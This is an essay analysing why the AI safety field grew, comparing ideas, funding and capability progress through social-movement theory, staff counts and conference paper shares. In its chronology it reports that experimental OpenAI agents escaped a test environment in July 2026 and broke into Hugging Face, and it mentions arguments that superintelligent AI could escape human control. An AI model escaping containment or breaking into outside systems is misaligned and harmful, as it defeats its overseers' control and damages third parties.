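# Why the AI safety field grew: ideas, money or capability progress

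## What grew, and the three explanations for it

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and the AI safety field is the people, organisations, papers and budgets devoted to it. In 2000 the field was a handful of people on mailing lists. The forum post *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that by 2025 dedicated organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. The shares reported in Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) imply that ten leading conferences accepted over a thousand safety papers that year. Several governments also ran safety institutes by then.

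People explain this growth in three ways. The ideas explanation is that arguments about dangerous machines persuaded readers, who changed careers and persuaded others. The money explanation is that a few rich donors, and later the AI companies, paid for work that would otherwise have stayed a hobby. The capability explanation is that AI visibly improved, and worries that had sounded like science fiction began to seem worth planning for. The choice between them is politically charged, because people who think the field won its audience by argument will listen to it differently from people who think donors bought that audience. But it does not settle whether the worries are correct, since donors can fund true claims and persuasive arguments can be wrong.

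Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the widest definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They concede that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophes from future systems, and treat bias or privacy as marginal.

The number of AI safety papers depends on how the field is defined. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for terms such as "safe", "robust" and "align", kept 383 papers, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers, reserving "safety" for work on keeping highly capable systems aligned, intelligible and secure, and putting robustness in ordinary systems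 in a separate class. A paper on mislabelled training data can therefore count as safety research in the first study but not in the second.

Most of the debate over growth concerns the narrower field of AI safety. Its central problems are alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers on discrimination and similar harms mostly work under the name AI ethics. Silva objects that the boundary between the two fields determines whose harm counts as catastrophe.

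### A short chronology

The worry is much older than the field. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines improved, the catastrophe "of the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Forty years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the first institute on the subject, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The institute, called MIRI since 2013, says it first set out to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It turned to alignment between 2000 and 2003, after Yudkowsky decided that such a machine would not automatically share human values.

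Discussion took place first on a mailing list called SL4, then on Overcoming Bias, a blog Robin Hanson started in 2006, and from 2009 on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's site, which the institute described as a key venue for recruitment. The institute had little money. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 over the winter of 2005–06, and in 2009 two former employees stole more than that from the institute. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, took shape in the same years and later supplied many of the field's donors and recruits.

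*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) credits its own first author, Roman Yampolskiy, with coining the term "AI Safety" in 2010. Others had used "Friendly AI" or "machine ethics". The paper estimates that only about 100 people were fully immersed in the work at the time.

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, started the same year, and Elon Musk soon gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists this gift beside an open letter from AI experts. The gift was eighty times what two donors had offered to match for Yudkowsky's institute in the winter of 2010–11. *Activism by the AI Community*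 (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as the landmark, followed by the founding of a Centre for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016 and a January 2017 meeting at Asilomar, which produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda of five problems.

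Regular grants followed. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had paid MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yet *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still described the field as "nascent" and without an independent conference.

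In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, which ended the Future Fund, a large new source of grants. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. MIRI credits ChatGPT's success with a much wider discussion of extinction in 2023, the year Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes.

The political fight came in 2026. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warning that AI firms were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slowdown.

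By the middle of that month, leading voices in the Trump administration had made EA a target, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) then described an effort to cast Amodei as the face of "doomerism", a term derived from "doomer", the critics' label for people who warn of AI catastrophe. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the Stanford Review, alleged a premeditated campaign. Other critics called the attack on EA a distraction from growing public concern, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

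### Five things that can grow

"Growth" here can mean growth in people, organisations, papers, budgets or public attention. These can come apart, because different decisions drive them.

The figure of 1,100 counts staff at safety organisations, as its compiler agreed when a commenter pressed the point. Someone who reads a book and decides to work on alignment is therefore counted only after a listed organisation hires them. An academic who works only on alignment is left out if their computer science department isn't on the list. Counting organisations instead would give a one-person outfit the same weight as the UK AI Security Institute, to which the same post assigns about 75 FTEs. Organisations also need a founder and a payroll, so one generous donor can fund several new ones in a year.

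Safety papers depend on professors, students and reviewers, most of whom answer to universities and companies. Their number also depends on the size of the conferences. The ten venues in Silva's study accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so the number of safety papers would have nearly tripled even if interest in safety had not grown. A fairer measure is the safety share, the percentage of accepted papers that are about safety.

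Budgets can depend on one person's decision or bankruptcy, while public attention needs no budget and changes faster than any of the other measures, including hiring. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports the pollster David Shor's finding that the salience of AI among American voters rose as much in one week, around the time of Coxon's resignation, as in the whole previous year. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

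Money might explain the growth in organisations and part of the growth in people, but not the growth in public attention. The delay between a cause and its effect also varies. A headline can follow an accident within hours, while a paper needs months of work and then review, so a jump in papers in one year may be a response to something that happened the year before.

### The case for each explanation

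The case for ideas starts from the order of events. Yudkowsky had set out the problem before any large donor funded work on it and long before AI could do anything alarming. Some of his readers joined the field, and some rich ones funded it. According to Timelines, several of MIRI's larger donors first met the institute through a Harry Potter fan fiction that Yudkowsky published in instalments from 2010. On this view, donors gave because the ideas had persuaded them. Mowshowitz, who shares the worry, gives the recent example of Representative Greg Casar, who came to take the risk of extinction seriously from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Wiener is a difficulty for this explanation, because he was famous and published the warning in 1960, yet no field followed. Defenders can reply that he gave readers a fear but no research problem to work on.

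Frightening ideas are common, though, and few of them ever lead to paid jobs. The money explanation starts from this fact. Its proponents point to field-building, meaning deliberate spending on training, fellowships, jobs and organisations to enlarge a field. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community held together by web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, with "large infusions of capital" behind it. Silva likewise credits "political and monetary influence" with moving political attention from present harms to existential ones, though this is a premise of the study, which measures the content of papers and not payments. In its strongest form, the money explanation doesn't require bad faith. Even if donors and recruits are all sincere, grants still decide which sincere people can do this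 work for a living.

For the capability explanation, both the texts and the grants are secondary. On this view, people had little reason to worry about powerful machines while machines were weak. That changed in stages as a program beat a world champion at Go in 2016, ChatGPT reached the public in 2022, and its more capable successor GPT-4 came out in 2023. People outside any movement could see this progress for themselves. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal start of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems to practical use. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of papers had risen since 2016 across the broad literature they reviewed, much of it ordinary engineering. They attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning, but called that an assumption and did not test it. Better AI may give people a reason to worry,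 but the capability explanation doesn't show why they would worry about extinction rather than jobs or surveillance.

If one explanation were the whole story, the record should show the following.

| | Ideas alone | Money alone | Capability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| When growth comes | After influential texts, and as converts recruit others | After large grants, allowing time to hire | After public milestones such as ChatGPT |
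| Where it comes | Wherever the texts circulate, funded or not | Among grantees and the people they train | Also in universities, firms and ministries that safety donors never paid |
| If donors withdraw | Recruits keep coming and find other employers | Growth stops | Growth continues while AI improves |
| If AI progress stalls | Growth continues | Growth continues while the grants do | Growth stalls |

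### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and multipliers

Hardly anyone holds one of these explanations in such a pure form, and much of the argument is about what kind of cause each factor is. Growing tomatoes illustrates the differences. Seeds are a necessary cause of the crop because nothing grows without them, but they are not a sufficient cause, one that brings about the result by itself, because they also need soil and water. A hard frost is sufficient to kill the plants but not necessary, since slugs can also kill them. Fertiliser is a multiplier, which may double the yield of plants already in the ground but produces no crop on its own.

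Ideas might be necessary for the field, because nobody can fund or join work on a problem that nobody has stated, yet explain little about its size. Money might be a multiplier, in which case the same grant would do a great deal in 2023 and very little in 1985. When causes multiply one another, there is no good way to say what percentage of the growth each produced. Suppose that ideas, money and capability each doubled the field, so that it grew eightfold. If any one of them had been missing, it would have grown only fourfold. By that measure each accounts for half of the final field, and the three shares add up to 150%.

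All such claims depend on what would have happened if one cause had been absent. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher attending an EA conference in October 2026, as saying of the movement's early work on AI that "without those pioneers... nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". Checking whether those pioneers were necessary would require a world that had ChatGPT but had never had LessWrong.

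A gardener who starts fertilising in June may credit the fertiliser when her tomatoes swell in July, but the long days and warm soil could also explain the growth. This is confounding, in which another factor moves together with the suspected cause and also affects the result. In AI, a single milestone can have several effects at once. ChatGPT made people curious about old arguments, gave donors and governments a reason to spend, and gave researchers something to study, so texts, budgets and staff could all rise afterwards whichever of them mattered.

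The three causes also affect each other. Readers who were persuaded became donors, who paid for more texts. Musk had long spoken of AI as a threat to humanity, and in 2015 he helped create OpenAI to guard against it. OpenAI then built ChatGPT, so worry about AI helped lead to one of the largest capability milestones, which in turn made that worry credible.

There is also only one AI safety field, with about 25 years of history, and over that time almost any two rising quantities will track each other. More years of the same would do little to separate the causes. A natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one suspected cause and leaves the others alone, can help. For example, a hosepipe ban in July cuts a gardener's watering without changing the weather.

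## What theories of social and scientific movements predict

Because there is only one AI safety field to study, it helps to compare it with older movements. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s over whether movements grow because people are aggrieved, because someone pays the organisers, or because circumstances create an opportunity. They tested their theories mainly on the American civil rights movement, and the theories yield predictions that can be checked against the history of AI safety.

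### Resource mobilisation

Until the 1970s the leading American theories held that movements start when people suffer some wrong, come to share a belief about its cause, and then act together. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, thought this overemphasised discontent, citing studies that had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they joined or started a movement. They assumed instead that every society holds enough discontent to supply a movement with followers, if the movement is well organised and can draw on the resources of some established elite.

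If discontent is always there, it can't explain why one cause takes off and another doesn't. McCarthy and Zald explained the difference by resources, which included legitimacy, facilities and labour as well as money. They even allowed that organisers sometimes create the grievance. One of their examples was Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for the elderly. Older people joined groups to lobby for it only after the bill had reached Congress, and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, created the body that organised them. The elderly did need money for medical care, but the groups grew out of political manoeuvring and only indirectly out of that need.

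McCarthy and Zald also took up a problem described by the economist Mancur Olson. Everyone gains if a movement succeeds, including people who did nothing, so few people will contribute time or money unprompted. Careers and other personal rewards help to solve this. Preventing human extinction is an almost pure case of the problem, so on this view most people who worry about AI will do nothing about it until they are offered paid work.

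They define a movement as only a set of opinions in a population in favour of some change. The organisations that pursue those opinions form an "industry", which can grow or shrink independently of the number of people who hold them. The 1,100 or so workers at dedicated safety organisations belong to the industry, and the far larger number of people who fear AI belong to the movement. "Conscience constituents" are supporters who give money or time although they won't benefit directly from success. Organisations that appeal mainly to such people tend to rely on paid professionals.

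From this they derived several hypotheses. As a society's spare time and money increase, movements receive more of both, in total and as a share. The more movements receive, the more new organisations form to compete for these resources. New organisations also become more likely as sympathetic outsiders get richer, even if the intended beneficiaries are poor.

Much of AI safety's history fits resource mobilisation theory. The worry appeared in print in 1960, but no field formed around it for forty years. When organisations did multiply, rich sympathisers funded many of them, and the organisations relied on staff rather than on members, as older movements had.

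But the theory is weaker at explaining which cause gets the money. American foundations had money when Wiener's warning was fresh. The Ford Foundation had other priorities, and funded dozens of civil rights groups in the late 1960s, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. McCarthy and Zald concede that their first two hypotheses imply nothing about which cause will gain from extra money, so they can explain why some field gained many paid staff after 2014, but not why that field was AI safety. Their argument about rich outsiders also begins with people who already hold the opinion and whose wealth tempts an organiser to start a group, so even the standard version of the money explanation puts persuasion before money.

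The idea of a conscience constituent, someone who supports a movement without standing to benefit directly from its success, also fits badly. A donor who thinks AI may kill everyone has a selfish reason to give, because they would die too. Olson's theory of collective action doesn't explain why people spent years discussing alignment without pay on mailing lists and LessWrong.

It would count heavily against resource mobilisation if organisations kept multiplying through several years of shrinking funding, or if a large, lasting rise in funding produced no new organisations. Even then, a defender could still argue for the theory, because McCarthy and Zald's hypotheses hold only if other things stay equal, and they called the first hypothesis more an "orienting postulate" than something to test directly. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*,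 a sociologist's annotated reading list, marks some of the article's hypotheses as "clearly wrong" and others as quite useful.

### Did donors lead or follow the civil rights movement?

McCarthy and Zald had claimed that outside money contributed to Black mobilisation in the 1960s. In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this claim by combining newspaper data on protests with data on the funding of civil rights organisations. Their study is the closest earlier test of whether donors can create a movement. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, summarises the result as "Mobilization precedes external funding". The funding declined after 1973, when the disruption had died down.

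Most foundation money for the civil rights movement went to moderate groups, increasingly so after the mid-1960s. The Ford Foundation's largest grants went to the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Jenkins and Eckert concluded that patrons had "channeled" organisations in a moderate direction, although some grants to known militants looked like sincere support, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from its more militant agenda. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that funding for moderate groups rose between 1950 and 1970. He attributed the rise to the radicals, whose militancy made donors more willing to fund moderates.

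A later study by Jenkins and Abigail Halcli covered foundation grants from 1953 to 1990. Barker (2010), in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, quotes their conclusion that foundation patronage was "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism", with the consumer-rights movement as the one notable exception. Barker, a critic of liberal foundations, doubts that the matter is so simple, and some of his evidence supports that doubt. In 1953, two years before the Montgomery bus boycott, American foundations made only four grants to social movements, worth $85,700 in all. Much of that was a three-year grant of $44,100 for voter education to the Highlander Center, a training school that later trained leaders for Martin Luther King's organisation. The grant was small, but it may have done more for the civil rights movement than far larger sums did in 1968.

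Money that arrives after a movement has started can also change its direction. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, studied the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 alongside the records of a donor, the Garland Fund. The NAACP had made lynching and mob violence its top priority. By 1925 it was badly short of money, and the fund then offered the largest donation in its history, tied to education. Francis argues that this was a main cause of the NAACP's shift to campaigning against segregated schools. She calls this "movement capture" and expects it to be strongest when organisations are young and donors are scarce.

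The order of events in AI safety resembles the one Jenkins and Eckert found. Yudkowsky's institute and the forums around it had been running for more than a decade before Musk gave $10 million, so large donors did not start the field. A modest early donor might still have mattered, as at Highlander. Civil rights donors, however, were funding offices for a movement that was already filling streets and jails, while AI safety had perhaps 100 committed people in 2010. If most of the later AI safety jobs depended on grants, donors did more to increase the size of this field than that of the civil rights movement, even though large donors arrived after both had started.

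The donors were also reacting to different things. Foundations in the 1960s saw protests on the evening news, which they feared or admired. Nobody was protesting about AI when the first large gifts arrived, so those donors were responding to arguments, progress in AI, or both. The civil rights evidence can't show which. Francis's condition for capture does fit, since for years AI safety had young organisations and few funders. But to show that capture happened, someone would have to compare the organisations' agendas before and after the grants, as she did.

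### Political opportunity and framing

Some sociologists objected that resource mobilisation gave too much credit to outsiders. An entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society distinguishes a version that stresses elite sponsors from the "political process" model, in which the grassroots supply the critical resources. Doug McAdam built the political process model from the civil rights case, hoping, as he recalls in the introduction to *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (2000), to arrive at a general theory of how movements emerge. McAdam and Moore (1989), in *Politics of Black Insurgency, 1930-1975*, used the model to explain the movement's course from 1955 to 1975. It has three elements: openings in the political system, organisation that the group already has, and a shared belief that action could succeed. An opening may be a crisis or a split among elites,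 but it leads to little unless an organised group is ready to use it.

The capability explanation fits most naturally with this theory. On this reading, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was the opening, and an organised group already existed on LessWrong, in EA and in a few small institutes. Other people were equally startled but had no organisation ready. Within a year, two governments had set up safety institutes.

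Still, McAdam was writing about people whom the political system shut out, which hardly describes a field with Musk among its backers. The events of September 2026 also fit the theory poorly, because political opportunities seemed to shrink and grow at once. The Trump administration's allies turned on EA and Amodei in the same weeks that public concern about AI rose sharply. The larger problem is that almost any event followed by growth can be called an opportunity in hindsight. To test the theory, a proponent would have to list the opportunities without looking at the growth figures. The theory would fail for AI safety if the field had grown just as fast in years without them.

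McAdam's "shared belief" element leaves a large place for persuasion, which is what framing theorists study. *The Emergence, Development, and Future of the Framing Perspective* (2014) traces the approach to a 1986 article by David Snow, Burke Rochford, Steven Worden and Robert Benford. A frame is a way of interpreting events that tells people what is wrong and what they could do about it. In this theory, organisers not only find people who agree with them but also recast their message until it connects with what the audience already cares about.

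AI safety changed its frame at least once. "Friendly AI" appealed to people who already took superhuman machines seriously. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave machine learning researchers problems they could work on without holding any view on whether AI could end the world. Both frames were present by 2021, when *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traced the field's motivation to old ideas of a "technological singularity" and to the recent use of machine learning in critical infrastructure.

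Framing also explains Wiener's case better than money does, because he had a warning but no research problem. But the evidence for framing is mostly hindsight, since people tend to call a frame resonant after it has worked. Its effect is also hard to separate from the other causes, because *Concrete Problems* appeared in the same year as the Go victory and soon after the first large gifts. If the reframing mattered, interest should have risen most among researchers who encountered the problem in its new form. An equal rise among people who had heard only the old version, or nothing at all, would point to one of the other causes.

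### Movements inside science

AI safety is a research field as well as a cause, and *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) deals with research fields directly. It borrows from the study of social movements to explain how new schools of thought emerge, gain prestige and become stable institutions. According to *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, the theory defines such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars, so an effort that meets no resistance is ordinary science.

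They offered four propositions, each with the proviso that other things are equal:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status thinkers have complaints about the main tendencies of their day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources such as research funding, jobs and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where members can have sustained contact with potential recruits.
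4. Its success depends on members framing its ideas in ways that match the concerns of the people they want to reach.

MIRI knew of this theory early. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, interviewed Frickel for it in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014). Frickel told him that the belief that science is driven by the best new ideas is common but largely mistaken. New ideas are "necessary but insufficient", and the ones that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances. Asked about practical uses, he compared the theory to a recipe for collective action by experts, still under development. AI safety is therefore a slightly compromised test of the theory, because a match between the two is weaker evidence if people in the field already knew the theory.

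The proposition on high-status complainants fits this history worst. No movement emerged around Wiener, who had both the status and the complaint, but one did emerge around Yudkowsky, who had no academic position in 2000. The field already had an institute, a forum and a body of writing when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, so prestigious people seem to have joined an existing movement, though a defender of the proposition could date the real emergence to that book. In 2021 Dean and colleagues were still describing the endorsements from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as recent. By 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, often called the godfather of AI, was telling *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias, in an interview that Silva quotes. High-status supporters may well have helped the field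 spread after it had emerged.

The theory's prediction about resources fits AI safety better, though not completely. Frickel and Gross treated money and opportunities to publish as the two basic resources, and they expected members to need secure university posts eventually. AI safety had workshops at the large machine learning conferences by 2021, and it grew even though much of its employment was in nonprofits and companies. Either university posts matter less than Frickel and Gross thought, or donors and firms supplied a substitute for them. The second possibility would support the money explanation, because an ordinary academic movement has no such substitute when departments won't hire.

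### How the field recruits

The best evidence on recruitment settings comes from *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Ahmed and colleagues released as a preprint in 2023 and published in 2024. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what it knows. The paper describes forums, prizes and career advice, which in Frickel and Gross's terms are places where newcomers can have sustained contact with members. A forum lets a student argue regularly with AI safety researchers even if none live nearby, and a prize pays an outsider to try a problem without being hired first.

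In a critical summary of the study's conclusions, Silva describes a dynamic but insular community that has developed mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and sources of authority. Its members share a focus on catastrophic risk and draw on overlapping funding networks. Ahmed and colleagues also observed that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it.

In this account, the forums persuade people, and funders in the same network can then pay them to continue. That is a plausible mechanism for growth, but a close reading of a community's own gathering places can't measure it. Such a study misses people who joined by other routes, such as a professor who took up alignment after using GPT-4 and has never read a forum post. It also doesn't compare AI safety with other young fields, where shared jargon and a small circle of funders might be just as common. And it can't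 show how many members would have joined anyway without the prizes and career advisers.

The charge of insularity fits the years of SL4 and LessWrong better than 2025, since most peer-reviewed technical safety papers now appear at mainstream conferences, which have their own reviewers. But publication there doesn't guarantee outside checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. The study was a pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. It included no papers from the rest of machine learning, so it can't show whether safety researchers check one another less than other machine learning researchers do.

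### Why a list of causes can't weigh them

Each of the three explanations now has a theory to support it, and the more inclusive theories allow for all three, which makes them hard to refute and of little use for deciding how much each cause mattered. The sociologist Joshua Bloom makes a similar complaint in Viewpoint Magazine's *Insurgent Practice and the Black Panther Party* (2015). He credits political process theory with moving the discussion forward, but says its proponents stacked up variables "as if they were all these independent determinants" and missed the importance of what people do.

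If each of Frickel and Gross's four conditions is either present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations. AI safety shows us only one of them, because by 2023 it had famous supporters, money, places to recruit and a frame that machine learning researchers could use. We would expect the field to grow if all four conditions mattered equally, but also if money caused nearly all the growth and the other three contributed little.

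Around 2010, the AI safety field was tiny. It had arguments and a lively forum but little money and few famous supporters. Arguments and a place to discuss them were evidently not enough to build a large field in ten years. But AI was also weak in 2010, so the field's small size fits the capability explanation as well as the money explanation.

Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies reveal little about the broader forces behind a movement and that he would like to see comparative work. For AI safety, that means finding a natural experiment or comparing the field with a concern that had some of the same advantages but failed to grow, such as the worry about nanotechnology.

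## Growth figures set against AI milestones

A cause has to come before its effect, so comparing dates is an easy way to test the three explanations. Several people have counted AI safety staff or papers each year. Their counts differ on when the field's growth accelerated, partly because they counted different things and partly because they used different methods.

### Staff at safety organisations

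The figure of 1,100 workers in 2025 comes from a list that one person compiled and posted on two web forums. The compiler used an AI research tool to find safety organisations, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had working on safety. When readers asked, the compiler described the numbers as intuitive guesses informed by team pages, LinkedIn and each group's published work. The list had 70 technical entries, with about 620 FTEs still active, and 45 policy, governance and advocacy entries, with 489 FTEs. In 2022 the same person estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

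The compiler fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. Technical and non-technical staff together grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40% a year. Most of the difference comes from non-technical staff, whom the curve leaves out. Their number grew 71% a year, rising fivefold over the three years. Technical staff doubled, growing 26% a year, which is close to the fitted rate.

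Some of that fivefold rise reflects a looser definition. In 2022 the compiler counted only work on reducing existential risk and, after readers objected to a higher figure, put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research institute, at four people. In 2025 the compiler put it at 25. Someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of those people did work relevant to governing very advanced AI. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs, nearly three times the compiler's 2022 estimate for all non-technical work. These organisations presumably hired more people after 2022, but the Leverhulme case suggests that much of the increase came from the looser definition.

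The technical curve uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety workers in 2010, the year it started. A reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people in the world did this kind of research then. The curve shows about 50, which its compiler agreed was too high. If 30 is right, technical staff grew by about 35% a year over the next decade, not 29%. The method also hides hiring at existing organisations, because the total can rise only when a new organisation appears.

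Other readers thought the total was too low, and not only because it leaves out academics who work elsewhere. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the list missed many Chinese groups, and put the centre's technical staff at 18 FTEs where the list had 10. Another reader noticed that the compiler's estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the old version to over 100 in the new one. This reader suspected that people enter the count years after they start the work, which could make the 2025 total 50 to 100% too low. The compiler attributed the revision partly to the new way of filling in past years and partly to a longer list.

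The undercount would not affect the growth rate if it stayed proportional, but it may not have. In a comment on the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the compiler suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the staff of new effective altruist organisations. Nobody has a yearly count of academics working on safety.

Staff counts also reflect the number of jobs, which can grow much more slowly than interest. MATS is a fellowship programme in which established safety researchers mentor newcomers. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, a forum post by the founder of a safety organisation, applications for MATS fellowships grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. At those rates, three years would bring nearly six times as many applications but only twice as many researchers. The writer argues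 that founders deserve more status and admits to a conflict of interest. Applications also take little effort, and one person can send many. Still, the 1.25-fold figure is close to the growth in technical FTEs, and the gap between the two rates suggests that a shortage of jobs has limited headcount more than a shortage of willing people. That favours the money explanation for staff numbers, though a shortage of experienced managers would produce the same pattern.

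Safety hiring may have grown more slowly than AI as a whole, even by the faster estimates. One reader put the growth of the rest of the AI field at 30 to 40% a year, noting that OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. If that is right, safety organisations employed a shrinking fraction of the people working on AI. Safety's share of published research rose, however.

### Papers

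In 2026 a forum project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. The model read each paper's title and abstract and labeled it as safety, ethics, reliability, or general work on capabilities. It labeled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place when the project ended.

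Silva's study of ten conferences shows almost the same rise, from 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

The two projects' agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because they could easily have made the same mistakes. Both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relied only on titles and abstracts, and sorted papers into nearly identical classes. The three conferences in the forum project also supplied 59% of the papers in Silva's study.

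Silva tested the labels against a second model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep a paper as a candidate for the safety or ethics class. They agreed on 85% about whether safety or ethics was a real aim of the paper or only a side note, but much of that agreement could be chance because most papers pass this check. This second decision determines which papers enter the final count, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The trend is more reliable, because a looser count that kept every candidate rose in the same way and was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final count in each year.

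Broader definitions of AI safety give much larger numbers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which keeps a database of scientific articles, trained a model to find anything "in the ballpark" of AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 such articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, roughly twenty times the number in Silva's six years. Annual output grew by 312%, or about 33% a year, with an especially big jump in 2023. Safety was still only about 2% of AI research. That share is larger than Silva found in any year up to 2023, as expected from the looser definition.

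In ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, the number of articles with at least one American author grew by 66%, against 365% for China and 1,481% for India. The ten most productive organisations were all universities, companies or a national academy, and none was dedicated to safety. A donor network centred on America and Britain is unlikely to have caused the growth in India, but much of this literature is ordinary engineering, which no safety donor was trying to create. The country figures are also hard to reconcile with the earlier worldwide rise of 312%, since only China and India among the ten leading countries grew by more than 180%. Many articles have no recorded country, which may explain some of the difference.

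### How much of the rise is just bigger conferences

The forum project's figures make it possible to separate growing interest in safety from the growth of the conferences themselves.

In 2022 the three conferences accepted 4,998 papers, of which 48 were about safety. In 2025 they accepted 12,249, of which 744 were about safety.

- Safety papers rose by 744 ÷ 48, or 15.5-fold.
- Accepted papers rose by 12,249 ÷ 4,998, or 2.45-fold.
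- The safety share rose from 0.96% to 6.07%, or 6.3-fold.

Safety papers at the three conferences grew about 15.5-fold from 2022 to 2025, because total accepted papers grew 2.45-fold and safety's share of them grew 6.3-fold. That is almost four doublings, about 1.3 from bigger conferences and 2.7 from safety's larger share. If the share had stayed at its 2022 level, the conferences would have accepted about 118 safety papers in 2025.

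The same calculation on Silva's figures for 2020 to 2025 gives a 38-fold rise in safety papers, from a 2.9-fold rise in accepted papers and a 13-fold rise in share. In both cases most of the growth came from safety taking space from other topics. Older studies don't allow this check. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for papers published up to 2019 and found a significant increase since 2015. But they included fairness, privacy and the explanation of ordinary models, and they didn't compare the rise with the growth of AI research overall. They list the growing number of places to publish as a possible source of bias.

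### The curves beside the milestones

The table shows the two series alongside the best-known capability milestones. The middle columns count organisations on the forum list by founding year, leaving out one group that the compiler entered twice. The paper figures come from the forum project on ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Year | Milestone | New technical organisations | New non-technical organisations | Safety papers | Safety share |
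|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A program beats a Go champion | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| 2017 | – | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| 2018 | – | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| 2019 | – | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0.3% |
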